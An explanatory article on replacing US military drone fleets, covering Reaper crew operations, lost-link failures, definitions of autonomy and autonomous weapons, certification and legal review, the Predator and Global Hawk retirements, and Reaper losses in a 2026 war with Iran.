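# Replacing military drone fleets: retirement plans, autonomy, certification and human control

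## How remotely piloted aircraft work and what autonomy and assurance mean

A remotely piloted aircraft has no one aboard. A crew on the ground directs its flight and its weapons over a data link, sometimes from another continent. The best known are American: the MQ-1 Predator, the unarmed RQ-4 Global Hawk and the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed propeller aircraft. The basic Reaper can fly for more than 20 hours without weapons and more than 12 with them, by the figures of the defence news site TWZ. Air forces bought such aircraft in quantity after 2000 and flew them mostly where opponents could do little to shoot them down. They are now retiring them or losing them in combat. They want successors that cost less, do more by themselves, or meet stricter safety standards for flight over towns and among airliners. ("Uncrewed aircraft" is the wider term. It covers any aircraft with no one aboard, including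 those that largely direct themselves.)

How much more a successor does by itself depends on the starting point, and a Reaper already does a good deal without its pilot.

### One sortie

One crew routinely launches a Reaper and another flies its mission. On 3 September 2023, for example, a crew in Africa launched a Reaper, and a crew from an Air National Guard squadron in Ohio then flew its mission in the area of US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. The aircraft came down in the sea, and investigators blamed an inexperienced pilot and an overbearing supervisor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*.

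The Air Force divides each drone flight between two crews, an arrangement it calls remote split operations. As the 178th Wing, an Air National Guard unit, describes it, a small launch crew works at the forward airfield, where an antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. That crew takes off, then hands the aircraft over to a mission crew in the United States, who fly it through a satellite link and hand it back for landing. The satellite link reaches over the horizon but adds delay. A command takes 1.2 seconds to arrive, according to Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper*. This delay matters a lot to someone hand-flying the last fifty feet of a landing, but hardly at all when the aircraft is circling at altitude.

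A Reaper's basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, according to Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. They may never see the aircraft in person. A squadron in Missouri had been flying Reapers since 2011 before one first visited its base, for an open house in July 2024, Task & Purpose reported. Fresh crew members relieve tired ones in mid-flight. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3* (2023), which sets the operating rules for the Reaper, they change one seat at a time so that someone is always watching the aircraft.

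Much of the flying is already automatic. An autopilot can follow a planned route, and newer software can also take off and land. In July 2021 a crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used a satellite link to taxi a Reaper and take off from Creech, 55.6 miles away, Air Combat Command reported. Before that, every take-off and landing had needed a specialised crew on site. The software still needs human supervision for flight safety, a spokesperson for the training wing said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. But once an automatic approach in cloud has begun, the manual forbids pilots to switch the system off unless flight safety or air traffic control requires it. Commanders may also authorise suitably equipped aircraft to land in zero visibility.

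The aircraft can land itself in fog, but under the same manual it cannot release a missile until the crew has positively identified the target and pulled the trigger. The crew keeps the master arm switch and the trigger out of the firing position until they intend to fire, and a sensor operator must work the laser during an attack.

### When the link drops

Lost link means that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its data connection and must follow preset or autonomous behaviour. A Reaper's preset behaviour is the "emergency mission", a stored route that it flies by itself.

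If the link fails, the aircraft mostly follows a plan people made a little earlier, so crews must keep that route current throughout the flight. They check its status at least once an hour, and pilots revise it for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace. When the aircraft is returning from beyond line-of-sight range, typically 70 nautical miles, pilots delete each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, until the whole route lies within range of the launch crew's antenna. At low altitude, they must also leave enough room for the turns the aircraft would make if the link failed at that moment.

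The plan for a lost link can fail in several ways. In August 2017 a Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link and crashed without attempting its emergency mission, Air Force Times (2019) reported. In another Predator crash, U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that failing flight software had probably corrupted the emergency mission itself. The aircraft flew towards a waypoint nobody had planned and descended into the ground. In a third crash, U.S. Air Force investigators found that the crew had lost only the return link, which shows them what the aircraft is doing. They thought the aircraft was flying its emergency mission, but it was still responding to their controls, with the throttle at idle.

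A Reaper crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 is the most instructive case because the automation worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence of events. The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on the approach, so he landed by hand. He touched down normally and pulled the throttle back to ground idle. Three seconds later the aircraft lost the signal from the ground. Its lost-link software applied full power and took off again, as designed. Six seconds after lift-off the signal came back, and the aircraft returned to the pilot's throttle setting, which was still at idle. It slowed and stalled. The pilot pushed the throttle forward 17 seconds after lift-off and pitched up steeply, which made the stall worse. The $21.5 million aircraft then hit the runway.

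Procedure required crews to match their own throttle to the automatic setting or switch off the ground antenna, so that a returning signal could do no harm. The board named the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure as the two causes. Either the software or an attentive pilot could probably have flown the aircraft away safely, but the trouble came when control passed from one to the other without the pilot preparing for it.

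Accident boards don't report on lost links when the aircraft flies home safely, so this evidence doesn't give a failure rate.

### Four functions

A Reaper sortie involves at least four jobs that a designer can automate separately. The first is flying, which means keeping the aircraft stable, taking off, landing and coping with faults. The second is navigating, which means following a route and changing it when weather or terrain requires. Software that does these two jobs provides flight autonomy. The third is carrying out the mission task, which means deciding where to search, what to look at next or how to position for an intercept. Software that does this provides mission autonomy. The fourth is selecting a target and engaging it.

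On a Reaper the first job can be almost wholly automatic, and the second is automatic along a route that people maintain. The crew does most of the third and makes the decisions in the fourth. No single "level of autonomy" therefore describes the aircraft well. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies that sorted machines into such levels. It told the Pentagon to drop the idea because a system can be at several levels at once, and the split between human and computer can shift from one phase of a mission to the next. In an extreme case, the aircraft at Kanoya went from manual control to automatic and back in 15 seconds.

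The board also objected on practical grounds that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how it and its operator work together. Designers who treat higher levels as the goal add functions without considering the effect on the whole system. The resulting system can be brittle, meaning it performs well in the expected situation and badly outside it.

It also matters what the autonomy is for. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) compares a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified with one that finds a target by itself and then hands the tracking to a person. Both share the work between human and computer, but the second is far more troubling because the machine makes the most important choice, which is what to target. The paper proposes a definition with blanks to fill in: a weapon with autonomy of level *n* in functions *x*, *y* and *z*. Keeping levels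 in the definition seems right, because a level can be informative once the function it applies to is named.

US policy uses only the fourth job to decide whether a weapon system is autonomous. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. An aircraft could therefore take off, cross an ocean, search an area and land without help, and still not be an autonomous weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a debate in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A manufacturer's claim that an aircraft is "autonomous" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four jobs the aircraft does itself.

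### Three approvals and the tests behind them

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. "Acceptably" can mean several things, and different officials judge each one.

Airworthiness certification addresses the risk that an aircraft will crash and hurt people on the ground. An authority finds that a design is safe to fly within stated limits, and a military type certificate is one form of that finding. The Air Force approved automatic landing on the Reaper through its airworthiness process, but the manual still requires local commanders to weigh the risk at their own runway with their own crews. The manual also notes that the Reaper's navigation equipment is not certified for satellite-guided instrument approaches. Inside the United States, the aircraft may leave restricted and warning areas only under arrangements with the Federal Aviation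 Administration, the civil regulator, so a Reaper that is airworthy enough for a war zone may still lack an airliner's access to airspace.

In a legal review of a weapon, a state determines whether its armed forces could use it lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that joined the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States never ratified the Protocol but has conducted its own reviews since 1974, as Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules*. Even after a weapon passes review, a commander can still use it in an unlawful attack.

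In a policy review of autonomy, officials assess whether people keep enough judgment over the use of force. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to examine certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The government set this rule itself and can tighten or loosen it without changing a treaty.

A drone can meet any one or two of the three requirements without meeting the rest. A safe aircraft might carry an illegal weapon, and a lawful weapon might leave too little to human judgment or be carried by an unsafe aircraft.

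Testing produces the evidence for these approvals, and Wood and Hamilton point out that the legal review, the policy review and the test programme all draw on the same underlying material. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task. Operational testing is closer to validation, because military crews try the system in conditions similar to those of real use. Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* reports that an Air Force acquisition office tested automatic landing on the Reaper in October 2020 and that operational test pilots first flew it in February 2021. Its approval for general use appears in the manual of January 2023.

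This orderly path was not always the usual one. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the autonomy then in service had bypassed formal testing because commanders needed it urgently in Iraq and Afghanistan. Units often learned to use it in combat. Formal testing also has limits, because a test covers only the conditions somebody thought to try. At Kanoya, technicians had twice replaced an antenna in the troublesome data link, and it passed its checks both times.

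Test evidence goes out of date faster when an aircraft uses machine learning. A model benefits from retraining on recent enemy activity, but even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton note that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development. That could catch a bad design early, but the aircraft would still need flight tests. Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides a less trusted controller when the aircraft nears an unsafe state.

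### How a fleet changes

Retirement means withdrawing an aircraft type from service, usually to free its money and crews for something else. Backfill means buying more of the same type, or a similar one, to replace losses. For example, after heavy Reaper losses over Iran, a senior general testified in 2026 that the US Air Force would "buy back" some of the lost aircraft, according to UAS Vision's *USAF Defines Requirements for MQ-9A Replacement*.

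An upgrade keeps the airframe and changes what is in it. The Reaper's Multi-Domain Operations package, which appeared in 2022, added jam-resistant navigation, sturdier control links and more automation, and doubled the electrical power, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. The package could not make a slow aircraft fast, so an air force that wants more speed needs a replacement, which is a new type that takes over the old one's work, though perhaps in a different way. Some planners now want replacements to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in combat, even though they expect to use them again.

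Such plans tend to go wrong on timing. Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft and loses six a year to accidents and enemy fire. If the factory closes five years before a successor arrives, the fleet will be down to 70 by the time it does. That may be tolerable if the air force expected it. But if a war then destroys 20 aircraft in a few weeks, the air force can't replace them quickly, because the manufacturer has moved its workers and suppliers have stopped making parts. Restarting the line could take years and cost more per aircraft than before. Until the successor is ready, the air force can look for unsold or second-hand aircraft, bring old ones out of storage, or fly fewer missions.

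## The retirement of the Predator and the Global Hawk

The US Air Force retired the Predator roughly on schedule because its replacement had already been flying for ten years. It proposed retiring much of its Global Hawk fleet in 2012 and was still trying to retire the rest in 2026.

### From Predator to Reaper

In February 2017 the Air Force announced that it would retire the MQ-1 Predator early in 2018 and fly only the MQ-9 Reaper (DefenceTalk, *USAF Prepares for All MQ-9 Force as MQ-1 Predator Retires*, 2017). By then the Air Force had flown the Predator in combat for 21 years and the Reaper for ten. A Reaper pilot quoted in *Sun setting the MQ-1 Predator* (Thompson, 2018) said the Air Force was making the change because the Reaper carried more, flew twice as fast and could stay longer over the troops it was supporting. A single type also needs only one training course and one stock of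 spare parts.

The US Air Force retired the Predator on 9 March 2018 with a ceremony at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A crew from the 489th Attack Squadron flew the last local flight. In a region Thompson did not name, the 15th Expeditionary Attack Squadron flew the last "combat line", a standing patrol that a unit keeps supplied with aircraft and crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Elegy for the Predator* (2018) reported that Predators had flown more than two million hours in total and that one was on a combat mission in the Middle East during the ceremony.

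Reapers took over all the Predator's combat lines, so the crews' work continued with a different aircraft. Little had to change on the ground because the Reaper could fly from the same kind of two-seat control station. Museums took some of the retired Predators.

Replacing the Predator with the Reaper was about as easy as a replacement can be, because the same company built both aircraft, the factory was already producing the Reaper, and squadrons had years to switch. But the Reaper did the same job in the same way, circling slowly over places with little air defense. The Air Force had bought a better aircraft of the same kind and put off the question of what would happen over a defended country. Heavy Reaper losses later raised that question again.

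### Global Hawk against the U-2

The Global Hawk carries no weapons, so its operators never decide whether to fire. It also flies more autonomously than the Predator did. It takes off, follows a stored route and lands by itself, while a pilot directs it with a keyboard and mouse. These differences mattered little in the long debate over its future, which was about money and sensors, and later about missiles.

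The Air Force had meant the Global Hawk to replace the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the Cold War that flies above 70,000 feet. General Michael Moseley, who led the service from 2005 to 2008, wanted to speed up the change because the Global Hawk could fly 30-hour missions and the U-2s were wearing out. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he described fuel leaking beside bundles of chafed, arcing wires. Even so, the Air Force agreed to keep the U-2s that intercept signals until commanders in the Pacific and Korea felt the Global Hawk could do that work.

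The Global Hawk's price then went up. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must review any programme whose cost per aircraft rises sharply and certify to Congress that it should continue. Ash Carter, then the Pentagon's head of purchasing, certified the Global Hawk in 2011 but cut 11 aircraft from the order, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. All 11 were Block 30s, the version with cameras and eavesdropping equipment that was supposed to replace the U-2. The Air Force also cut its order for the Block 40, which carries a radar for watching the ground, from 22 to 11. A budget official told the magazine that 11 would still be enough to keep two patrols going around the clock.

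In January 2012 the Pentagon proposed to drop the Block 30 altogether and keep the U-2. Carter, by then deputy secretary, said in a briefing that the Block 30 had "priced itself out of" its mission, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The next day General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the Block 30 had turned out no cheaper to operate than the U-2 and that its sensors were worse in many respects. He expected the aircraft to go into "usable storage" in case anyone wanted them later, the magazine reported.

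Much of the dispute was about cost per flight hour, which depends on how much a fleet flies. The figure spreads the fleet's fixed costs, such as engineers and contractor support, over the hours flown that year. If fixed costs are $200 million and each flight hour adds $10,000, a fleet that flies 10,000 hours costs $30,000 an hour, while the same fleet flying 20,000 hours costs $20,000 an hour. A new aircraft with few hours therefore looks expensive, and its hourly cost falls as commanders use it more, even if it becomes no more efficient. The figure also leaves out how much of each flight is spent on travel. An aircraft that stays up for 30 hours can spend a larger share of its flight on surveillance than one that must return sooner so its pilot can sleep.

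Congress refused the proposal. The Senate was willing to retire the Block 30, but the House was not, and the House prevailed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the final text for fiscal 2013 cited the surveillance needs of regional commanders and barred the Air Force from spending any money to "retire, prepare to retire, or place in storage" a Block 30. The ban on storage ruled out Schwartz's plan. Lawmakers also ordered the service to keep each aircraft operational until the end of 2014.

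In February 2014 Chuck Hagel, then Defense Secretary, reversed the choice. He said the Global Hawk's running costs had come down and the Pentagon would keep it and retire the U-2. He described the decision as a close call. The Air Force has not yet retired the U-2 fleet.

In a little over two years, the Pentagon had proposed retiring each aircraft in favour of the other. This probably helped the members of Congress who wanted to keep both, since they could now cite the Pentagon's own arguments for each.

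### The 2019 shootdown

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4A near the Strait of Hormuz with a surface-to-air missile. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. The aircraft belonged to a small Navy group called BAMS-D, which flew early Global Hawks over the sea. These were Block 10 aircraft, which the Air Force had retired in 2011 with three quarters of their design life unused. Under the plan Air & Space Forces Magazine described, three of the retired aircraft went to the Navy as a stopgap and two went to NASA.

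Iran's shootdown of a Global Hawk was the best evidence yet that the aircraft was too vulnerable. The Global Hawk is large and flies slowly and predictably, and its altitude did not protect it. TWZ's *Four U-2S Spy Planes Would Be Restored In Bill* places Iran in a lower tier of air-defence threat than China or Russia. Eight months later, the Air Force asked to retire its Block 20s and Block 30s. The shootdown may have influenced that request but can't fully explain it, because the service had been trying to get rid of the Block 30 since 2012 on grounds of cost.

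The incident also counted slightly in the drone's favour. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have had much less room to do that if Iran had killed or captured a U-2 pilot. The Navy also stayed with the Global Hawk design. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman carries on with BAMS-D support* reported that the Navy planned to withdraw the remaining BAMS-D aircraft in 2022, but their successor, the MQ-4C, is also a version of the Global Hawk.

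One loss near one coast doesn't show what would happen elsewhere, but longer-range missiles create a broader problem. A high-flying spy plane can stay in international airspace and look sideways into a country. From 60,000 feet, the horizon is about 300 miles away. If a missile battery on the coast can reach 200 miles out to sea, an aircraft that stays out of range can see at most 100 miles inland, and in practice less, because hills and buildings block the view at such a shallow angle. Each increase in missile range reduces how far inland the aircraft can see from a safe distance, so it can gradually become useless, at least against a country with the best missiles.

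### What Congress asked for

After the shootdown, Congress partly relented. It approved retiring four Block 20s in fiscal 2021, and the Air Force then asked to retire 20 Block 30s, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Weighs Planned Global Hawk Block 40 Retirements and Replacement Fielding*. By mid-2022, Congress had allowed both retirements to begin, ExecutiveGov reported.

Under a Pentagon programme called SkyRange, some retired Global Hawks carry instruments that track hypersonic missiles during test flights, a job that had depended on ships spread out along the route. They suit the work because they can fly high for a long time and don't face enemy fire on a test range.

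That left the Block 40 Global Hawk. In June 2022 an Air Force contracting officer gave the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, a retirement date of fiscal 2027 for that version, according to a letter obtained by Breaking Defense. The Air Force was planning a classified replacement and, Defense Daily reported, considering when to retire the Block 40 and introduce its successor.

By 2021, the law barred the Air Force from retiring either the Global Hawk or the U-2 until senior Pentagon officials certified that the replacement would cost less to run per flight hour. They also had to certify that it would give commanders equal or greater capability by the time the old aircraft left service.

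Anyone could compare the Predator with the Reaper, so it would have been easy to judge whether the Predator's replacement offered "greater capability". This is much harder to judge for the Global Hawk, whose replacement is a secret aircraft and some satellites. A satellite can pass over a defended country but is soon gone, whereas a Global Hawk can watch one place for a day but has to stay out of range of the country's defenses. Which is more capable depends on the war a commander is planning for, and outsiders cannot check the answer if the replacement is classified.

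Congress later chose a blunter rule, which applies however good the replacement is. In 2023 the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to block any retirement of Block 40s, as Aviation Week's *Senate Committee Blocks RQ-4 Block 40 Divestment* reported. The defence policy act for fiscal 2024 then barred the Air Force from retiring Global Hawks, or letting the fleet fall below ten, through fiscal 2028, according to the summary in LegiList's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*. To retire them sooner, the Air Force would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

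These acts authorise spending but do not provide the money. The act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, extended the ban on retiring Global Hawks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA*, it was still undecided how the Air Force would pay to keep flying the aircraft that Congress had protected. Unless a separate spending bill covered the cost, the service would have to take the money from elsewhere in its budget.

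### The Block 40 and the U-2 in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Report on Force Structure Changes for the Fiscal Year 2026 Defense Budget* (2025) listed neither the U-2 nor the Global Hawk among the Air Force's retirements. The Department of War's *Report on Force Structure Changes for the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* (2026), issued in May under the Pentagon's new name, schedules all 23 U-2s for retirement in fiscal 2027 and nine Global Hawks in fiscal 2028.

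The plan to retire the Global Hawk in fiscal 2028 conflicts with the law, because the ban on retirement covered that year even before Congress extended it. The plan's figure of nine aircraft is also odd. The Air Force took delivery of 11 Block 40s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Grumman Awarded Global Hawk Modification Contract*, and Defense Daily later counted ten. If only nine remain, the fleet is already below the legal minimum. The Department of War explained neither the date nor the number. It also booked $192 million of the plan's $354 million in five-year savings in fiscal 2027, the year before the aircraft are due to leave, which suggests that they would fly little in their final year.

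The Air Force says it wants to retire the Global Hawk because it is a "single, non-survivable platform", and to spend the money on a more resilient group of surveillance systems designed for use against an equal opponent. It gives similar reasons for retiring the U-2, adding that parts are scarce and the ageing aircraft are becoming a safety risk. Cost was the main complaint in 2012 but is now secondary. The two retirements would save about $543 million over five years, while the Air Force requested $338.8 billion for fiscal 2027 alone.

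The case for keeping the U-2 is that it is still in use. *U-2 Fleet, Half of A-10s Would Retire*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the aircraft flew in support of the 2026 war against Iran, according to US Central Command, and that the Air Force did not say what could replace it in such missions. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that a U-2 could survive near modern air defences, because the aircraft can be useful in a war while staying well outside their range.

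Two possible successors are partly known to the public. A stealthy high-altitude drone, unofficially called the RQ-180, appeared in Greece in 2026, but TWZ noted that nobody outside the classified world knows how many exist. The Space Force aims for "early" fielding of some new surveillance satellites in 2028. The U-2s would be gone by the end of September 2027. Even if the satellites arrive on time, commanders would have less coverage than now for at least some months if there are few of the secret drones. The Air Force is probably right that neither old aircraft would last long close to China's defences, but it has not shown publicly what would do their everyday work in the meantime.

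In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee released a draft spending bill that would stop the Air Force from retiring more than two U-2s in fiscal 2027. The Air Force had requested no money to operate and maintain the fleet that year. The draft included $81 million for overhauls to restore four of the aircraft, but the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final text.

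## The MQ-9A Reaper: a planned retirement overtaken by combat losses

When the US Air Force first tried to stop buying the Reaper in 2020, it had about 300 and expected to fly them into the 2030s. Purchases eventually ended and the production line closed. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and lost dozens of Reapers within months. The Air Force, which had told the manufacturer it no longer wanted the aircraft, was soon trying to buy more.

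### The end of production

The MQ-9A, the version the Air Force flies, first saw combat in Afghanistan in 2007. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes its main job as attacking fleeting targets in "permissive environments", where air defences are weak.

In its budget request for fiscal 2021, the Air Force said it would buy its last 24 Reapers in fiscal 2020 and end the programme at 337 aircraft instead of 363. The manufacturer, General Atomics, had expected orders to tail off over three to five years, according to Air Force Magazine's *Abrupt End to MQ-9 Production Surprises General Atomics*. Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, said Reapers were "easily shot down" and that the Air Force couldn't take them into a war against a strong opponent. *The Air Force Is Looking for a Successor to its MQ-9 Reaper* (2020) reported that he wanted to build new kinds of aircraft as the production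 line closed.

The Air Force had asked for about $172 million to begin shutting down the production line, but Congress instead provided $286 million for 16 more Reapers, C4ISRNET's *Get ready for another fight over the future of the MQ-9 Reaper* reported. The aircraft flew from 20 bases in 17 states, so many members had a local reason to protect it. When the Air Force again requested no Reapers for fiscal 2022, Representative Ken Calvert also pointed to military demand, saying that almost every regional command had told his subcommittee it needed more of them, and the House panel proposed buying six, according to Defense Daily.

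The Air Force planned to begin withdrawing Reapers in 2030 and finish by 2035, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Reimagining the MQ-9 Reaper* (2021). If losses stayed at peacetime levels, it could close the factory before then without running short of aircraft. It expected to have 351 Reapers in fiscal 2022 and was losing three or four a year to accidents, bad weather and failed links, according to Chomsky's *U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper fleet falls below operational minimum* (2026). At that rate it would have lost about 30 by 2030, which would hardly matter because the whole fleet was about to be retired.

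Most accounts say that MQ-9A production ended in 2025, but some say 2024. According to Aviation Week's *Debrief*, General Atomics' president said in 2026 that the line had closed nearly two years earlier for lack of American orders. NAVAIR's *U.S. Marine Corps receives final MQ-9A Reaper, concluding rapid delivery effort* (2025) reports that the Marine Corps received its last MQ-9A in June 2025. The company may have started building its last MQ-9As in 2024 and delivered them in 2025.

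### Losses over Yemen and Iran

The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, shot down two Reapers in the summer of 2019. Chomsky reported that they shot down at least seven more in March and April 2025. Totals for Yemen differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper* says the Houthis destroyed at least a dozen, while The Washington Times (2026) counts 17 over nine years. Even the lower figure was a bad sign, because TWZ ranks the Houthis as a bottom-tier opponent.

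Losses came much faster over Iran. Eleven Reapers, more than one a day, were lost by 9 March, according to a CBS report cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*. A news report of 9 April put the total at 24. A ceasefire slowed the fighting that month, but some strikes resumed within weeks. On 13 August the Washington Post reported that the military had lost at least 45, citing three officials. The report also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026).

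The Air Force lost so many Reapers partly because it used them so much. They flew deep into Iran and stayed there for hours, TWZ reported. Videos released by US Central Command show strikes on missile launchers, some moving along roads. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, called the Reaper the war's "most valuable player". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*, he said the military used it far more than any other aircraft against more than 13,000 targets. Officials gave the number of aircraft lost but not the number of flights over Iran, so outsiders can't calculate how risky a single flight was.

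### Fleet counts that do not reconcile

On 12 May 2026, Lieutenant General David Tabor, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for plans and programs, told a Senate subcommittee that the service had about 135 Reapers left. Senator Kevin Cramer brought up a minimum of 189 aircraft at the same hearing, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). Earlier fleet figures come from the magazine's own tally and from budget documents cited in *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The usual reference for losses is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which collects press reports and official statements for Congress.

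| Date | Reapers | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 (start of fiscal 2025) | 231 in the fleet | Air Force | Trevithick and Altman |
| 30 September 2025 (end of fiscal 2025) | 182 in the fleet: 158 active, 24 Air National Guard | Air Force | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 1 October 2025 (start of fiscal 2026) | 165 in the fleet | Air Force | Trevithick and Altman |
| 9 April 2026 | 24 lost over Iran | US military | Congressional Research Service |
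| 12 May 2026 | about 135 left | Air Force | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 12 May 2026 | 189 as the minimum | Air Force | Air Force Times |
| 13 August 2026 | at least 45 lost over Iran | US military | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The two counts for autumn 2025 are one day apart but differ by 17 aircraft, and neither source explains the gap. The lower count, 165, fits later events better. A fall from 165 to 135 is a loss of 30, and people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine in May that nearly 30 had gone. Starting from 182, the loss would be 47.

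Tabor's figure of 135 is 54 short of the 189-aircraft floor, but the fleet was already 7 to 24 short before the war began, depending on the count. It's unclear how firm the floor is, since Tabor said the Air Force was still supplying all 56 combat lines it owed to commanders around the world. But a fleet of 135 provides about 2.4 aircraft per line, compared with 3.4 for a fleet of 189, so fewer are left to cover training, repairs and further losses.

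The figure of 45 covers the whole US military, which had about 185 Reapers before the war, 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps. A Marine spokesman said his service had lost none. If all 45 belonged to the Air Force, it had lost 27 per cent of its fleet and had about 120 left. But the total of 185 leaves out Reapers flown by intelligence agencies, and the officials did not say whether their count of losses included those aircraft. The April figure is also ambiguous, because TWZ described the 24 as Air Force aircraft, while Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Research Service says 42 U.S. aircraft were lost or damaged* described them as US military losses.

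Another total of 45 was already circulating in June. The Washington Times reached it by adding 28 losses over Iran to the 17 over Yemen, so it isn't an early version of the August count. The Congressional Research Service repeated the August figure in October, but this doesn't confirm it because the Service relied on the same newspaper report. Its list has a separate entry for three "MQ-1" drones, at least one of which Trevithick and Altman think was probably an Army Gray Eagle, a related design.

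Combat explains only a small part of the longer decline. The Air Force expected to have 351 Reapers in fiscal 2022 and had about 135 in May 2026, a drop of 216. The highest loss counts for Iran and Yemen total 62. The fleet listed in budget documents shrank by 66 in the year before the war, more than the number lost over Iran by August. A plan to transfer 100 Reapers out of the Air Force, which Defense Daily reported when the service was preparing its fiscal 2023 cuts, may explain part of the decline. The Air Force therefore entered the war with a much smaller reserve.

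### How the aircraft were lost

Officials have described three ways the military lost Reapers in the war, but not how many it lost in each. Iranian air defences shot some down. Iranian attacks destroyed others on the ground, two officials confirmed in ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026). An unspecified number crashed after their crews lost the communications link, another official told the Washington Post. In July, a defence official gave a partial breakdown, saying that Iran had downed roughly 30, according to The Jerusalem Post. If that was right, shootdowns made up at least two thirds of the 45 losses.

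The Reaper's low speed gives it little chance of escaping a missile. A Reaper flying at 200 knots, ten nautical miles inside the range of a missile battery, needs three minutes to get out. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers that distance in about 20 seconds. A fast jet might turn away and make the missile run out of energy, but a Reaper generally can't.

The Reaper is at risk at both high and low altitude. At 25,000 feet it is above the reach of most guns and shoulder-fired missiles, but a radar on flat ground can in principle detect it from about 190 miles away. Lower down, hills may hide it from distant radars and its cameras get a closer view, but more kinds of weapon can reach it. The Post reported that the Reapers over Iran often flew low.

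The third weakness is the Reaper's radar signature, meaning how strongly it reflects a radar's signal. The Reaper is not stealthy, and small changes would not help much. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of its signature, so halving that distance means cutting the signature to one-sixteenth. That would require a new shape with weapons carried inside, which in practice means a new aircraft.

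The Air Force was also losing Reapers to equipment failures. One fell into the Mediterranean in December 2024 because its propeller came off (*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea*, 2025). Investigators found that a chafed wire in another Reaper's fuel control unit starved its engine over the Middle East on 31 August 2025 (Air Combat Command, *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released*, 2026). The crew glided it for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing, and US forces then destroyed it (White, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, 2026).

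### Options for a backfill

Tabor told the senators in May that the Air Force wanted to buy as many MQ-9As as it could within the fiscal year. He also said the service "certainly" did not see the Reaper as attritable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force greenlights requirements for MQ-9A Reaper drone replacement* (2026). With a full set of sensors, a Reaper can cost up to $50 million.

General Atomics said it could offer fewer than ten Reapers, including about five that it would have to build from spare parts. In June the Air Force confirmed that it would buy "several", which the company had made for other customers who no longer needed them. The company also suggested bringing decommissioned Reapers back into service, but the Air Force told Trevithick and Altman that its storage site in Arizona, the "Boneyard", had none. The site did have more than 50 old Predators, which mechanics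 had already stripped for parts to keep Reapers flying. Restarting the MQ-9A production line would take two to three years, according to a Congressional Research Service estimate reported in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026).

That left the MQ-9B, a larger version of the Reaper that General Atomics was still building. Its wingspan is 79 feet, compared with 66 for the MQ-9A, and it carries about 28 per cent more. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives its range as 6,000 nautical miles, compared with 1,400 for the older aircraft. A fully equipped MQ-9B costs about $30 million, though the company said it could lower the price by leaving equipment out.

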